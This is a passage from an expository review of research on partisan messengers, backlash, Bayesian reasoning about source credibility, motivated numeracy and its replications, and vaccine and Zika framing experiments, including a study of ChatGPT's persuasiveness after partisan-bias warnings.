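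Distrust of the journal did not clearly reduce belief in what it reported. All participants later read a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Trump supporters who knew about the endorsement were about as likely as other Trump supporters to believe this statement and to believe in human-caused climate change. Most of them had probably made up their minds about the climate years before, so one quotation might have changed little, whatever its source. The result is weaker evidence of whether people would believe a distrusted source about an unfamiliar danger.

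DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, measured belief more directly. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, or that every job an immigrant takes means one fewer for a citizen. Each person discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT in three short exchanges. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence. Before the conversation, each person saw one of four things, chosen at random:

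- a blank waiting screen
- a general warning that AI systems can be biased
- a warning that ChatGPT's training material leaned towards the party they opposed
- the same partisan warning, with a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, beside a politician from that party, and details of his donations and statements

People who saw the blank screen became less attached to their mistaken belief by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The general warning made no detectable difference. The partisan warning reduced the change to 0.93 points. The version that added Altman reduced it to 0.86, which is 28% less than with the blank screen, though the true reduction could plausibly be from 16% to 40%. ChatGPT therefore kept nearly three-quarters of its persuasive effect even when people had just read that it favoured their opponents. Complete changes of mind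 fell more steeply, from 34.4% of people to 22.1%.

Participants who saw the stronger warning wrote and argued more than the others, which fits the lens account better than the shortcut account. The effect was no greater among strong partisans or people who particularly disliked the other party. It also didn't depend on whether the mistaken belief matched participants' own party's position, as it might if people were protecting their party's beliefs. The experiment may have been too small to detect such differences, but it gives little reason to think that only strong partisans discount a messenger from the other side.

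People may trust chatbots partly because they do not yet associate them with a party. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025), 1,000 people judged political headlines. Participants discounted a media-rating service's labels when the labels clashed with their politics, while ChatGPT's assessments had similar effects on liberals, moderates and conservatives. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results suggest a chatbot would lose some of this advantage if politicians persuaded people it had taken a side.

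### Whether distrusted messengers push people away

A messenger who persuades less than others may still be worth having, but sending no message is better than using a messenger who pushes people towards the opposite view. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure whether people end up further from the messenger's view than they would have been without the message. ChatGPT's users moved towards its position even after the strongest warning, so it was less persuasive but did not push them away on average.

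In *Boomerang Effects in Science Communication*, Hart and Nisbet (2012) showed 240 adults simulated news stories about how climate change might harm people's health, and varied which groups were the potential victims. The stories backfired among Republicans, whose support for policies to limit climate change fell. Hart and Nisbet suggest that party loyalty affects how strongly readers identify with the victims, and that weak identification can turn readers against helping.

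Hart and Nisbet varied the victims in their stories, not the messenger, and the backlash they found concerned support for a policy. Their study therefore does not show that people recoil from distrusted speakers. It also had only 240 participants, split by party and story, so its estimates for Republicans come from a small group.

Larger experiments have mostly failed to find backlash against information. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, define backlash as a change of attitude away from the position that the information supports. They ran three experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Some saw evidence for gun control, some saw evidence against it, and others saw none. Feelings about guns were strong at the time, so if backlash were common, opponents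 of gun control should have become more opposed after seeing evidence in its favour.

None of the three experiments found a backlash. People generally moved in the direction of the evidence, if they moved at all. Because averages can hide a few individuals who go the other way, Guess and Coppock conclude only that backlash is rare. A later list of eight corrections, *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, leaves this conclusion unchanged. Guess and Coppock also cite research by Wood and Porter, who tried to make factual corrections backfire in 36 ways and succeeded in only one. In one exception, correcting false beliefs about vaccines made people who were already wary of vaccination less willing to be vaccinated. Two of the researchers on that study found the same result in a second one.

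Guess and Coppock distinguish their findings from research on party cues, which can move the two parties' supporters in opposite directions. For example, Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues asked Americans in October 2020 how likely they would be to take a free Covid vaccine if one became available (*Endorsements vs. information*, 2025). About two-thirds said they were likely to. When they added to the question that Trump had endorsed the vaccine, that share fell by about 9 percentage points. The fall came from Democrats and people who leaned towards them, while strong Republicans became somewhat more willing.

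Democrats were less willing to take the vaccine with Trump's endorsement than with no endorsement, which is backlash against an out-group messenger. By contrast, in a 2022 experiment from the same project, information about a coming winter surge and the value of booster shots raised people's willingness to get a booster by more than 8 points, with similar effects in both parties. Some of the project's other information had no effect, but none of it divided the parties as Trump's endorsement did.

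The two sets of findings are compatible. A warning from a distrusted messenger contains an argument, which usually persuades people, and a cue about its source, which may put them off. In the chatbot experiment, the argument had a much larger effect. The vaccine question briefly described the product and named Trump as its endorser, so people had no new argument to weigh against his endorsement. Similarly, someone who hears only that a disliked group is worried about AI may become less worried, while someone who hears the group's reasons will more often move slightly towards its view.

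### The usual size of the effect

Party labels have their largest effects on opinions of the messenger. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports an experiment on proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. On a scale from 0 to 10, Republicans trusted a messenger from their own party 1.03 points more than one from the other party, and Democrats 1.26 points more. Support for geoengineering rose by only 0.37 points among Republicans and 0.41 among Democrats, about a third as much. Treating the loss of trust as a measure of disbelief or opposition would therefore greatly overestimate the harm to the message.

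The chatbot experiment gives the best single estimate of the effect on belief. Its strongest warning left people's mistaken beliefs about 0.22 standard deviations stronger than they would have been without the warning. This is far smaller than the drops of 0.85 and 0.63 in Trump supporters' trust in *Nature*, though the comparison is rough because the experiments used different messengers and topics. A hostile party label will probably remove around a quarter of a good argument's effect on belief. Cohen's effects of one to three points on a seven-point scale are unusually large.

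A lack of solid information is one of several conditions that make the effect larger. In Cohen's job-training experiment, half of the reports relied on vague appeals to principle and half on scientific evidence. When liberals learned that Democrats opposed the programme, they thought the vague arguments were weak, but they thought the scientific evidence was as strong as before. Their support for the programme still fell as much with the evidence as without it.

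Surprise also matters. Trump supporters who had thought *Nature* very unlikely to endorse a candidate lost two to three times as much trust in it as those who had been sure it had endorsed one. A messenger known for neutrality therefore has more to lose from taking sides than one whose politics are well known. Zhang suggests that backing a candidate is riskier than arguing for particular policies, citing an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues in which climate scientists who did the latter lost little or no credibility.

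Other people can also attach a party label to a messenger. In October 2020 an endorsement by Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious-disease expert, raised willingness to take a Covid vaccine by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties. By the following April, after Trump began attacking him strongly, Fauci's endorsement no longer helped. Baxter-King and colleagues caution that the second survey covered only people still unvaccinated, so the attacks may not explain the change.

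## Telling identity protection from reasonable distrust

ChatGPT was about a quarter less persuasive to people who had read that it favoured their political opponents. They may have been protecting their identity, but they may also have been reasonable, because a source that takes its facts from one side is more likely to be wrong. Telling the two apart requires a standard for how much a given source should change someone's mind, and probability theory provides one.

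### How far a warning should move a hearer

Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. It works with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A hearer who sees a 10% chance that a danger is real gives it odds of 1 to 9. These are her prior odds. After a warning she should multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not:

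posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not

Suppose a hearer thinks a danger is 10% likely to be real, and a careful source who warns about 80% of real dangers and 10% of false ones warns her about it. The likelihood ratio is 8, so her odds should rise from 1/9 to 8/9, a probability of 47%. A warning from an alarmist who warns about 90% of real dangers and 80% of false ones has a ratio of only 1.125, so it should raise her estimate to just 11%. The alarmist misses fewer real dangers, but his warnings carry little information because he would probably have given them even if the dangers were false.

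Counting cases gives the same answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 alleged dangers are real. The careful source warns of 80 real dangers and 90 false ones, so 80 of its 170 warnings are right. The alarmist source warns of 90 real dangers and 720 false ones, so 90 of its 810 warnings are right.

| Source | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a warning | Belief after no warning |
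|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 10% | 8 | 47% | 2% |
| Alarmist | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 11% | 5% |
| Misleading | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 5% | 13% |

A warning should lower the hearer's belief in a danger only if she thinks the source is more likely to give it when there is no danger than when there is, as with the misleading source in the last row. A chemical company might behave like this if it kept quiet about its own leaks and spread rumours about its rivals' products. Few distrusted messengers behave this way. Someone who thinks that campaigners give warnings whether or not there is danger has a reason to ignore them, but no reason to feel safer on hearing one.

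By this standard, backlash should be rare, and most experiments have found that it is. Even the Democrats who became less willing to take a Covid vaccine on learning that Trump endorsed it may have been reasonable. In October 2020, they could have thought he was more eager to endorse a vaccine rushed out before the election than a well-tested one. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, note that Kamala Harris, then the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, had voiced doubts about taking a vaccine released by Trump's administration. The survey can't show whether people reasoned this way or simply reacted against Trump.

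The percentages should describe the particular warning, including its quality. If a hearer expects a scientist with real evidence to present it, and the scientist offers only a loose analogy, she may reasonably end up less convinced than if he had said nothing, even though she thinks him honest.

The ratio also reflects the judgements that make up messenger credibility. A source who can't tell real dangers from false ones will warn about both equally often, which gives a ratio of 1 however honest he is. A source who profits from alarm, or whose friends all expect him to be alarmed, will warn about more of the false ones. A source's politics can therefore be a fair reason to distrust him if it affects what he would say. Neither the hearer's dislike of him nor the trouble she would have with her friends if she agreed is a fair reason in itself.

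Further warnings count in full only if they are independent. If a second careful source examines the danger separately and also warns, the hearer should multiply the odds by 8 again, which raises her estimate from 47% to 88%. If the second source only repeated the first, her estimate should stay at 47%.

Trusting people with similar values can be reasonable too. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) point out that everyone relies on far more science than they could understand at an expert level. People manage this by consulting others who share their outlook, because they can reliably judge what those people know. Kahan thinks this usually works well but fails when people's positions on a factual question become signs of group membership.

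### Kahan's rival model

Under Bayes' theorem, a hearer multiplies his prior odds by a likelihood ratio, whether 8 or 1.1, but the theorem doesn't specify how to arrive at that ratio. In Kahan's model, the hearer's wish to reach a conclusion that suits his group determines the ratio, so the hearer can do the multiplication perfectly and still be biased. Kahan calls this politically motivated reasoning, which is identity-protective cognition applied to political disputes. On the Cultural Cognition Project's blog, he writes that few ordinary people define themselves by ideology. He uses their political outlook as a rough guide to the friends and colleagues whose opinion matters to them.

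Two people might both think a danger is 10% likely, and both judge that a warning about it is only 1.125 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. One discounts the warning because he has seen its source raise false alarms for years, the other because his colleagues would laugh at him for taking it seriously. Both end up at about 11%, so a researcher who records only their beliefs before and after the warning cannot tell which of them was biased.

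If Kahan is right, two people who have the same prior beliefs but belong to different groups should weigh the same evidence differently, whereas confirmation bias alone would lead them to weigh it alike.

A motivated listener may also change his view of a source according to what it reports. Suppose he treats a source as careful when it reports no danger and as alarmist when it warns. If he starts with a 10% estimate of the chance of danger, it falls to 2% without a warning and rises only to 11% with one. If the source is in fact careful, it will warn in 17% of cases, so his estimate will average about 4% after he hears from it. A listener who always treated the source as careful would average exactly 10%, because her occasional rises to 47% would balance her frequent falls to 2%.

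An unbiased hearer therefore cannot expect the evidence to move her in a particular direction. If she could, she should have moved already. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that real people often violate this rule. Their beliefs shift predictably as they sort themselves into ideological groups, and most rational explanations of polarisation overlook this. In *Rational Polarization* (2023), he argues that predictable shifts can still be reasonable when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the right response to it isn't obvious. Much of the evidence about untested technologies is ambiguous in this sense, so a predictable drift towards the views of one's friends is grounds for suspecting bias but does not prove it.

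### Why both models can fit the same data

People often think less of an expert who reaches an unwelcome conclusion. In the 2011 study of scientific consensus, subjects mostly accepted a professor as an expert when his position suited their values. Kahan's model predicts this, but so does Bayes' theorem if listeners are unsure how good the expert is.

Suppose that two people each think an expert equally likely to be careful, with the same figures as before, or a guesser who warns half the time whatever the facts. One of them is a sceptic who thinks the danger 10% likely, and the other is a believer who thinks it 90% likely. When the expert warns, each should revise two beliefs:

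| | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the danger is real | 10% → 19% | 90% → 95% |
| Belief that the expert is careful | 50% → 25% | 50% → 59% |

The warning halves the sceptic's trust in the expert and raises the believer's, although neither has a group to protect. A false alarm is the more likely explanation for the warning if someone already thinks the danger is remote.

But the sceptic should still become more worried. If he counts his doubts twice, by lowering his opinion of the expert and then using that lower opinion to discount the same warning again, he will reach only 14%. If his original 10% came from years of siding with his group, the calculation does not justify it.

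The sceptic and the believer at least moved in the same direction. Many researchers have seen a sign of irrationality when people with opposing beliefs both become more certain after seeing the same evidence. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when perfect reasoners would do this, using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how a hypothesis and its evidence can be connected. If only the danger affects how likely a warning is, and two hearers agree on how likely it is with and without the danger, both must move in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions if another factor, such as the source's motives, also affects the warning and they start with different views about that factor.

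For example, one person thinks a danger is 60% likely and is 90% sure that the source is the careful one in the first table. Another thinks the danger is 10% likely and is 90% sure that the source is the misleading one. After the same warning, the first person's estimate of the danger should rise to about 90%, and the second person's should fall to about 7%. *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, found in simulations that this kind of divergence was relatively common among the models it considered.

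Such examples prove that reasonable people could diverge, but not that the people in any particular experiment were reasonable. To establish that, a researcher would have to ask subjects beforehand what they thought of the source. *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, a 2019 review by the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath, makes a similar point about climate change. Someone who sincerely wants the truth may still reject a report by climate scientists if she thinks other sources are more credible. The review concludes that much of the evidence for motivated reasoning about the climate fits this explanation equally well. The difference matters for persuasion, because a more credible source might change her mind, whereas someone protecting his standing would need a way to agree without losing it.

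The usual experimental design makes the problem worse, as Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. Researchers can randomly assign people to read that gun control works or that it fails, but they cannot randomly assign people's politics. Liberals and conservatives differ in their group loyalties, but also in what they have read and already believe about guns, so either difference could be the reason they judge a study differently.

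### The motivated numeracy experiment

The best-known experiment supporting Kahan's model used a problem with a right answer. Kahan and his colleagues reasoned that if people disagreed about risk because they understood science poorly, those who were good with numbers should disagree less about what a table of data showed. If people disagreed because they were protecting their identities, those who were good with numbers might disagree more, because they would be better at finding support for their side.

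The researchers recruited 1,111 American adults in April and May 2013 and tested their numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. The average score was 3.7 out of nine. Each person then saw the results of an invented study and had to say what they showed. For some people the study tested a skin cream, and for others it compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. One version of the handgun results looked like this:

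| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* uses these figures to explain the common mistake of comparing 223 with 107 and concluding that bans increase crime. The correct method is to compare proportions. Crime decreased in 25% of the cities with a ban and 16% of those without, so in this version the cities with a ban did better. Other people saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reversed the right answer. The researchers chose the numbers so that either of the usual shortcuts would mislead.

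Overall, 59% of people got the problem wrong. When the problem was about skin cream, people's politics made no meaningful difference, and three-quarters of those who scored seven or more on the numeracy test got it right. When it was about handguns, only 57% of such highly numerate people did.

Kahan and colleagues measured polarisation by comparing people whose politics fit the right answer with people whose politics conflicted with it. Among people with a numeracy score of three, the first group was 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly. Among people with a score of seven, the gap was 45 points. Being good with numbers helped people mainly when the right answer fit their politics. It made conservative Republicans 21 points more likely to see that a ban had failed, but only 3 points more likely to see that one had worked. Liberal Democrats gained 32 points when the ban had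 worked and 11 when it had failed.

Kahan's explanation is that people put in effort selectively. When a numerate liberal glances at the table above, it seems to show that bans increase crime, so she keeps working until she finds the mistake. If the headings are swapped, the table seems at first to show that bans reduce crime, and she stops there with the wrong answer.

The claim that numerate people polarise more depends on the difference between the two gaps, which was 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could have been quite small. About half the subjects saw the handgun problem and only around a tenth scored seven or more, so perhaps 55 highly numerate people contributed to the result.

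Another finding, which the researchers had not predicted, suggests that prior beliefs affected the answers. People with average politics and numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the table showed crime rising after a ban. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people of all political views expected a ban not to work. If such expectations could affect moderates this much, they could also explain some of the gap between liberals and conservatives. A person who gets a surprising result has good reason to recheck the arithmetic, whether or not the result embarrasses her group.

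### What the replications found

Kahan and Ellen Peters, one of his co-authors, repeated the experiment with new subjects and got the same result. They argued that other researchers had failed to do so because their samples were small, easy to recruit and unrepresentative of ordinary Americans. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) was designed to meet this objection. The researchers published their plan in advance and used a nationally representative panel of 2,355 people, which one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable. Participants saw the original numbers attached to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

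People were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their side. But more numerate people did better by almost the same amount whether or not the answer suited them, so numeracy did not increase polarisation. On gun control, the original topic, politics made less difference among the more numerate half of participants (2 points) than among the less numerate half (19 points), though this contrast could be due to chance. Only taxation showed a pattern like Kahan's, and that could also be due to chance.

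Stagnaro and colleagues also report that in earlier attempts one independent team reproduced the effect in Australia, six teams failed to, and three had mixed results. They count *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) among the mixed ones, though other researchers describe it as a failure. In one of the failures, Ballarini and Sloman showed people competing interpretations of the data. According to a guest post about the study on Kahan's own Cultural Cognition Project site, the most numerate people were more willing than others to change their answers, and no more likely to misread a table that contradicted their beliefs.

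Maguire and colleagues did not find even the basic effect of politics. In the last week of October 2020, they gave 1,500 Americans similar tables about Covid, on topics such as masks, lockdowns and hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had promoted. Few topics were more partisan at the time, yet Democrats and Republicans answered almost identically. What people already believed seemed to matter more. One table compared Covid with seasonal flu, a question with no political side. In half the cases the data showed that a dry cough was more common with flu, but 86% of people overall read the table as showing that it was more common with Covid.

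The evidence that politics affects how people read data is fairly good, though the effect varies by topic and is usually smaller than Kahan first reported. The evidence that skill with numbers makes it worse is now weak. Stagnaro's results suggest that people who reason well are more often right, even on questions where the right answer is unwelcome to their group. This is a reason not to assume, in disputes between experts, that intelligent opponents are just better at rationalizing.

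### Paying people to be accurate

Researchers have tried to separate bias from honest disagreement by paying people for correct answers. Payment gives people a reason to put accuracy ahead of loyalty, but it shouldn't change the answers of those already trying to be right. In two 2015 studies, by Bullock and colleagues and by Prior and colleagues, payments or appeals for accuracy reduced partisan differences in answers to factual questions. People evidently knew, or could work out, some of the facts they had been denying.

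Paying people for correct answers has done less to reduce bias in how they read data. In *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022) gave 3,050 Americans a table about mask mandates and Covid cases. Before showing the table, they promised about two-thirds of the participants a dollar for the right answer. The payment made no difference to overall accuracy. Political bias was lower among those offered money, at about zero rather than 4 points for typical less numerate people and 9 rather than 15 points for more numerate people, but these differences could not be distinguished from chance. Stagnaro and colleagues count this study as another failed replication, yet among people offered money, the more numerate showed significantly more bias than the less numerate, as Kahan would predict.

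The effects also varied in ways that nobody had predicted. In an unplanned analysis, Chung and colleagues found that payment cut conservatives' bias by 24 to 30 points but increased numerate liberals' bias by 15. People favoured their own side's answer only when the numeracy test came after the table. These results make it hard to say whether money reduces bias in general. A dollar is also a small reward for a difficult calculation, and it doesn't help someone who doesn't know how to do the calculation.

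Simply asking people to be accurate has had some success. In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook found that asking people to form an accurate opinion changed how much party loyalty affected their support for an energy law. Support for a policy has no correct answer to reward. Forecasts of an unprecedented catastrophe are similarly hard to reward, since nobody can check the answers and pay the people who were right.

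When paying people for correct answers narrows a gap between parties, it shows that some of them were answering carelessly or repeating what their side says. The rest of the gap could come from sincere bias or from honest differences in what people have read and whom they trust, and the payments don't show which.

### Measuring what people believed before

If prior beliefs explain why liberals and conservatives read evidence differently, the difference should disappear among people with the same prior beliefs. Stagnaro and colleagues tested this by asking participants their views on the topic before showing them the table. Controlling for these views reduced the effect of political identity only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Prior beliefs had a separate effect of about 6 points.

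This is the best evidence here that something resembling identity protection exists, because it tests the prediction that most clearly separates Kahan's model from confirmation bias. It is not conclusive, because a brief question measures belief imperfectly. Two people who give the same answer about gun control may differ in their confidence or reasons, and political identity may reflect some of those differences. In addition, Stagnaro and colleagues asked people what a table showed, not whether they now believed it, and a person could read the table correctly and still reasonably doubt the study.

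In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand asked people how likely various political claims were to be true, gave them clues of known reliability, and asked again. They could then use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much each person should have changed their estimate. People who did better on a test of careful thinking came closer to the Bayesian answer, and there was little sign that they were more politically biased. The method avoids arguments about what counts as a fair likelihood ratio, but only because the researchers supplied the ratio. When people hear a real warning, they have to judge the source themselves, and in Kahan's model bias enters through that judgment.

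### Changing the threat and keeping the evidence

The most direct test would change how much a conclusion threatens people's group without changing the evidence or the source. The handgun experiment kept the numbers fixed but changed the topic from skin cream to guns, which people have prior beliefs about. The HPV vaccine experiment kept the arguments fixed but changed the experts presenting them, so a hearer who thinks an expert's values affect his honesty or judgement received different evidence.

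Kahan comes closer in *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, in which he changed the wording of a survey question about evolution. Among people with an average understanding of science, about 80% of the less religious agreed that humans developed from earlier species of animals, compared with about 30% of the religious. The difference disappeared when the statement began with "According to the theory of evolution". The religious people knew what scientists thought, but many would not state it as their own belief. Kahan concludes that the original question measures religious identity, not knowledge of science.

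The result is a good reason to be careful with polls, because people may use a question about risk to show whose side they are on. However, it is a limited test of how people weigh evidence. The new wording changes the question, so someone who sincerely rejects evolution can answer both versions truthfully. Participants also received no new evidence, so the result cannot show whether identity affects how people respond to it.

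DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot experiment is a more relevant comparison. The partisan warning did not reduce ChatGPT's influence detectably more among people whose mistaken belief matched their own party's position than among others. This result fits ordinary suspicion of a slanted source better than identity protection.

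## How a technical risk becomes a dispute between groups

Most risks never divide people by party. Americans of every political outlook get dental X-rays and live near power lines without arguing about it. *Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge*, a chapter by Kahan, compares the politics of 1,800 American adults with their views of various risks in spring 2014 and finds that only some of the risks divide left from right. In *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus*, Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues (2017) regard the absence of conflict over most risks as a problem for the theory of cultural cognition, because if people fit their beliefs about risks to their group's values, many more risks ought to divide them.

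The same risk can cause a bitter dispute in one country and none in another. The French argue about genetically modified food, while most Americans eat it without noticing. Public fear badly damaged the American nuclear industry in the 1980s, but the French took pride in the technology and made it their main source of electricity.

Kahan argues that people usually do well to rely on others who share their outlook. Members would soon stop relying on a group that regularly misled them about their health, so most groups end up trusting much the same science. This reliance stops working well when public argument ties a position on a risk to a group's worth. Kahan uses the term "antagonistic meme" for a slogan or argument that does this by linking the position to contempt for a rival group. ("Meme" here has its older meaning of an idea that spreads and changes as people repeat it.) Once such memes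 are common, a mother who says that a vaccine worries her is also telling her neighbours which side she is on, so she has a reason to protect her standing when she weighs the evidence.

### Two vaccines

Kahan's main example compares the vaccines against hepatitis B and HPV, both sexually transmitted viruses that can cause cancer. American states began requiring the hepatitis B vaccine for school in the 1990s without political controversy. The HPV vaccine caused a national dispute in 2007, yet during the same period about 90% of children were still getting the hepatitis B vaccine.

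*A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (Kahan, 2013) attributes the difference to how each vaccine reached the public. State health officials added the hepatitis B vaccine to their school requirements through routine guidelines, and most parents first heard of it from a paediatrician. Merck, which made the first HPV vaccine, wanted to establish it before a competitor's version arrived, so it applied for a fast-track review that the Food and Drug Administration reserves for treatments of serious diseases. Cervical cancer qualified, so the first approval covered only girls. Merck then paid for a national campaign to persuade state legislatures to require the vaccine for school.

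*School Mandates for HPV Vaccination* (Colgrove, 2010) reports that legislators in 41 states introduced bills to require the HPV vaccine for school attendance. Many parents therefore first heard of the vaccine through political news, including reports about a "slut shot". One liberal commentator wrote of conservatives, "They value your virginity more than your life", while a commentator on the right wrote, "Let's use teenage girls as lab rats for a monopoly". Merck suspended its campaign for the mandates in February 2007, but the dispute blocked legislation in every state but one. By 2013, only 33% of adolescent girls and 7% of boys had completed the course of injections.

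Kahan thinks that limiting the HPV vaccine to girls and putting the decision before legislatures both contributed to the dispute, but that where parents first heard about the vaccine mattered even more. They heard about it from news coverage that showed experts who visibly belonged to opposing camps, much as his experiment had done with invented experts. The Cultural Cognition Project's *HPV Vaccine* also cites a 2010 experiment by Gollust, Dempsey and colleagues, in which reading about political conflict weakened people's usual confidence in public health experts.

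Two cases are enough to show that a vaccine against a sexually transmitted virus need not cause a political dispute, but not to show which differences between the cases mattered. There were differences besides those Kahan emphasises. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for newborns since 1991, although he and Jamieson describe it as one that adolescents received at the time, like the HPV vaccine. Vaccinating a baby is less likely to make parents think about sex. The HPV dispute also came more than a decade later, when cable news and the internet could spread a slogan much faster.

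Some people objected for reasons unrelated to group loyalty. *Barriers and facilitators to HPV vaccination of young women in high-income countries*, a review of interview studies, quotes an American policymaker who supported school requirements for diseases that spread easily in classrooms, which HPV does not. A school requirement for the hepatitis B vaccine might have prompted a similar objection, but it caused little trouble. The Guttmacher Institute reports that critics of compulsory HPV vaccination included mainstream public health organisations as well as supporters of abstinence. People also had a fair reason to discount Merck's campaign, because the company stood to profit from a requirement whether or not one was needed.

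### Hepatitis B becomes political

The hepatitis B vaccine later became political. In 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Trump's health secretary and a critic of vaccination, replaced the members of the federal vaccine committee. *Very Few Parents Report Skipping or Delaying the Hepatitis B Vaccine* (KFF, 2025) reports that in December the new members voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending the dose at birth for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus. In a January 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF (2026), 85% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans were confident that the vaccine was safe for children. At least eight in ten supporters of each party were confident about the polio and measles vaccines, which the government still recommended for all children.

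The hepatitis B vaccine once caused no controversy but now divides the parties, which supports Kahan's view that nothing about hepatitis B itself determines whether people argue over it. The division existed before the committee's vote. In a survey that ended four days earlier, 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans, including people who leaned towards each party, said they would be likely to recommend the vaccine for a newborn in their household, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Although Public Overwhelmingly Supports Hepatitis B Vaccine for a Newborn* (2025).

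Actual vaccination had also been falling since mid-2023, more than two years before the vote. *Newborn vaccination rates for hepatitis B drop sharply* (Chatlani, 2026) reports that the share of babies vaccinated within a day of birth fell from 79.8% in 2022 to 65.6% in June 2026. *Why Hepatitis B Birth Dose Rates Are Falling* (Masters, 2026) links the decline to general hesitancy about vaccines. Years of partisan argument over Covid vaccines may have contributed, but these figures do not show whether the decline was greater in Republican families.

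### The Zika experiment

Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues tested the theory on Zika because it was a danger that had not yet divided people. The mosquito-borne virus was spreading in Latin America and could cause babies to be born with abnormally small heads. Surveys had found no meaningful differences in opinion by ideology or religion, although campaigners were already using Zika in arguments about immigration and climate change.

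In April and May 2016, the researchers had 2,400 American adults each read one of three news stories:

- "Public Impact of Zika Grows" contained only health information.
- "Global Warming Could Spread Zika, Group Warns" began by adding Zika to a list of dangers from global warming and quoted a group called Save our Planet.
- "Influx of Immigrants Could Spread Zika, Group Warns" began by adding it to a list of harms from "the flood of illegal immigrants" and quoted a group called Protect America's Borders.

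All three stories gave the same facts about birth defects and the same CDC advice on sex and pregnancy. Afterwards, people rated the risk from Zika in the United States and how worried they were that it would reach their area. The researchers combined the two answers into a score for concern, measured in standard deviations from the average. The scores below for the climate and immigration stories are approximate, because they were calculated by adding the reported changes to the health story's scores.

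| Story | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health only | −0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Global warming | −0.49 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Immigration | 0.16 | −0.06 | −0.2 |

The gap grew from 0.45 to 0.75 when the story mentioned global warming, entirely because hierarchical individualists were less concerned. When the story mentioned immigration, hierarchical individualists became the more worried group, and egalitarian communitarians were less worried than those who had read only the health information. Both sides therefore took the virus less seriously when the warning was linked to their opponents' cause. Average concern across the whole sample hardly changed, so a poll that reported only the average would have missed almost all of these shifts.

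The reversal is better evidence than the widening, which is barely statistically significant. When Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues sorted people by party and ideology instead of worldview, they could not detect the widening. They conclude that worldviews are the better measure, but the failure could also mean that the result is fragile. Every participant read a story about Zika, so the experiment can't show whether the climate version made hierarchical individualists less worried than before or only alarmed them less than the health version would have.

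The experiment also did not test contempt directly. The climate story linked Zika to a divisive cause without insulting anyone, so the result suggests that a link to an old quarrel may be enough to divide people. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out another explanation, that some readers simply discounted a warning from a campaign group they distrusted. They think this unlikely because the effect was stronger among people with a better understanding of science, who should have less need to judge a warning by its source.

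People who read either the climate or the immigration story also scored 0.12 standard deviations lower on a test of facts about Zika. Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians were more likely to accept false statements when fear of Zika suited their side. Among those who understood science somewhat better than average, this effect raised the likelihood of wrongly believing that Zika was breaking out in Europe by 27 percentage points. The effect was larger among people who knew more science, but that part of the finding needs caution because most attempts to repeat Kahan's similar result about numeracy have failed.

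Support for policies against Zika did not change. It was already high, which left little room for an effect. The researchers expect that repeated exposure to such stories would eventually divide people over policy too, but they didn't test this.

### Calling people "anti-science"

Some commentators treat doubts about vaccines, climate change and evolution as signs of the same hostility to science. Kahan warned in 2013 that linking the three could make vaccines divisive. Few Americans opposed vaccination, but positions on climate change and evolution were already symbols of large cultural groups.

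The Cultural Cognition Project tested the "anti-science" label on about 2,300 American adults, sorted by the risks that worried them. One type worried about dangers such as pollution and guns but not about legal marijuana or sex education in schools, and the opposite type had the reverse concerns. Some participants read an opinion article that described a mutating "anti-science virus" whose stages were disbelief in evolution, doubt about climate change and the belief that vaccines cause autism. A control group read an unrelated news story.

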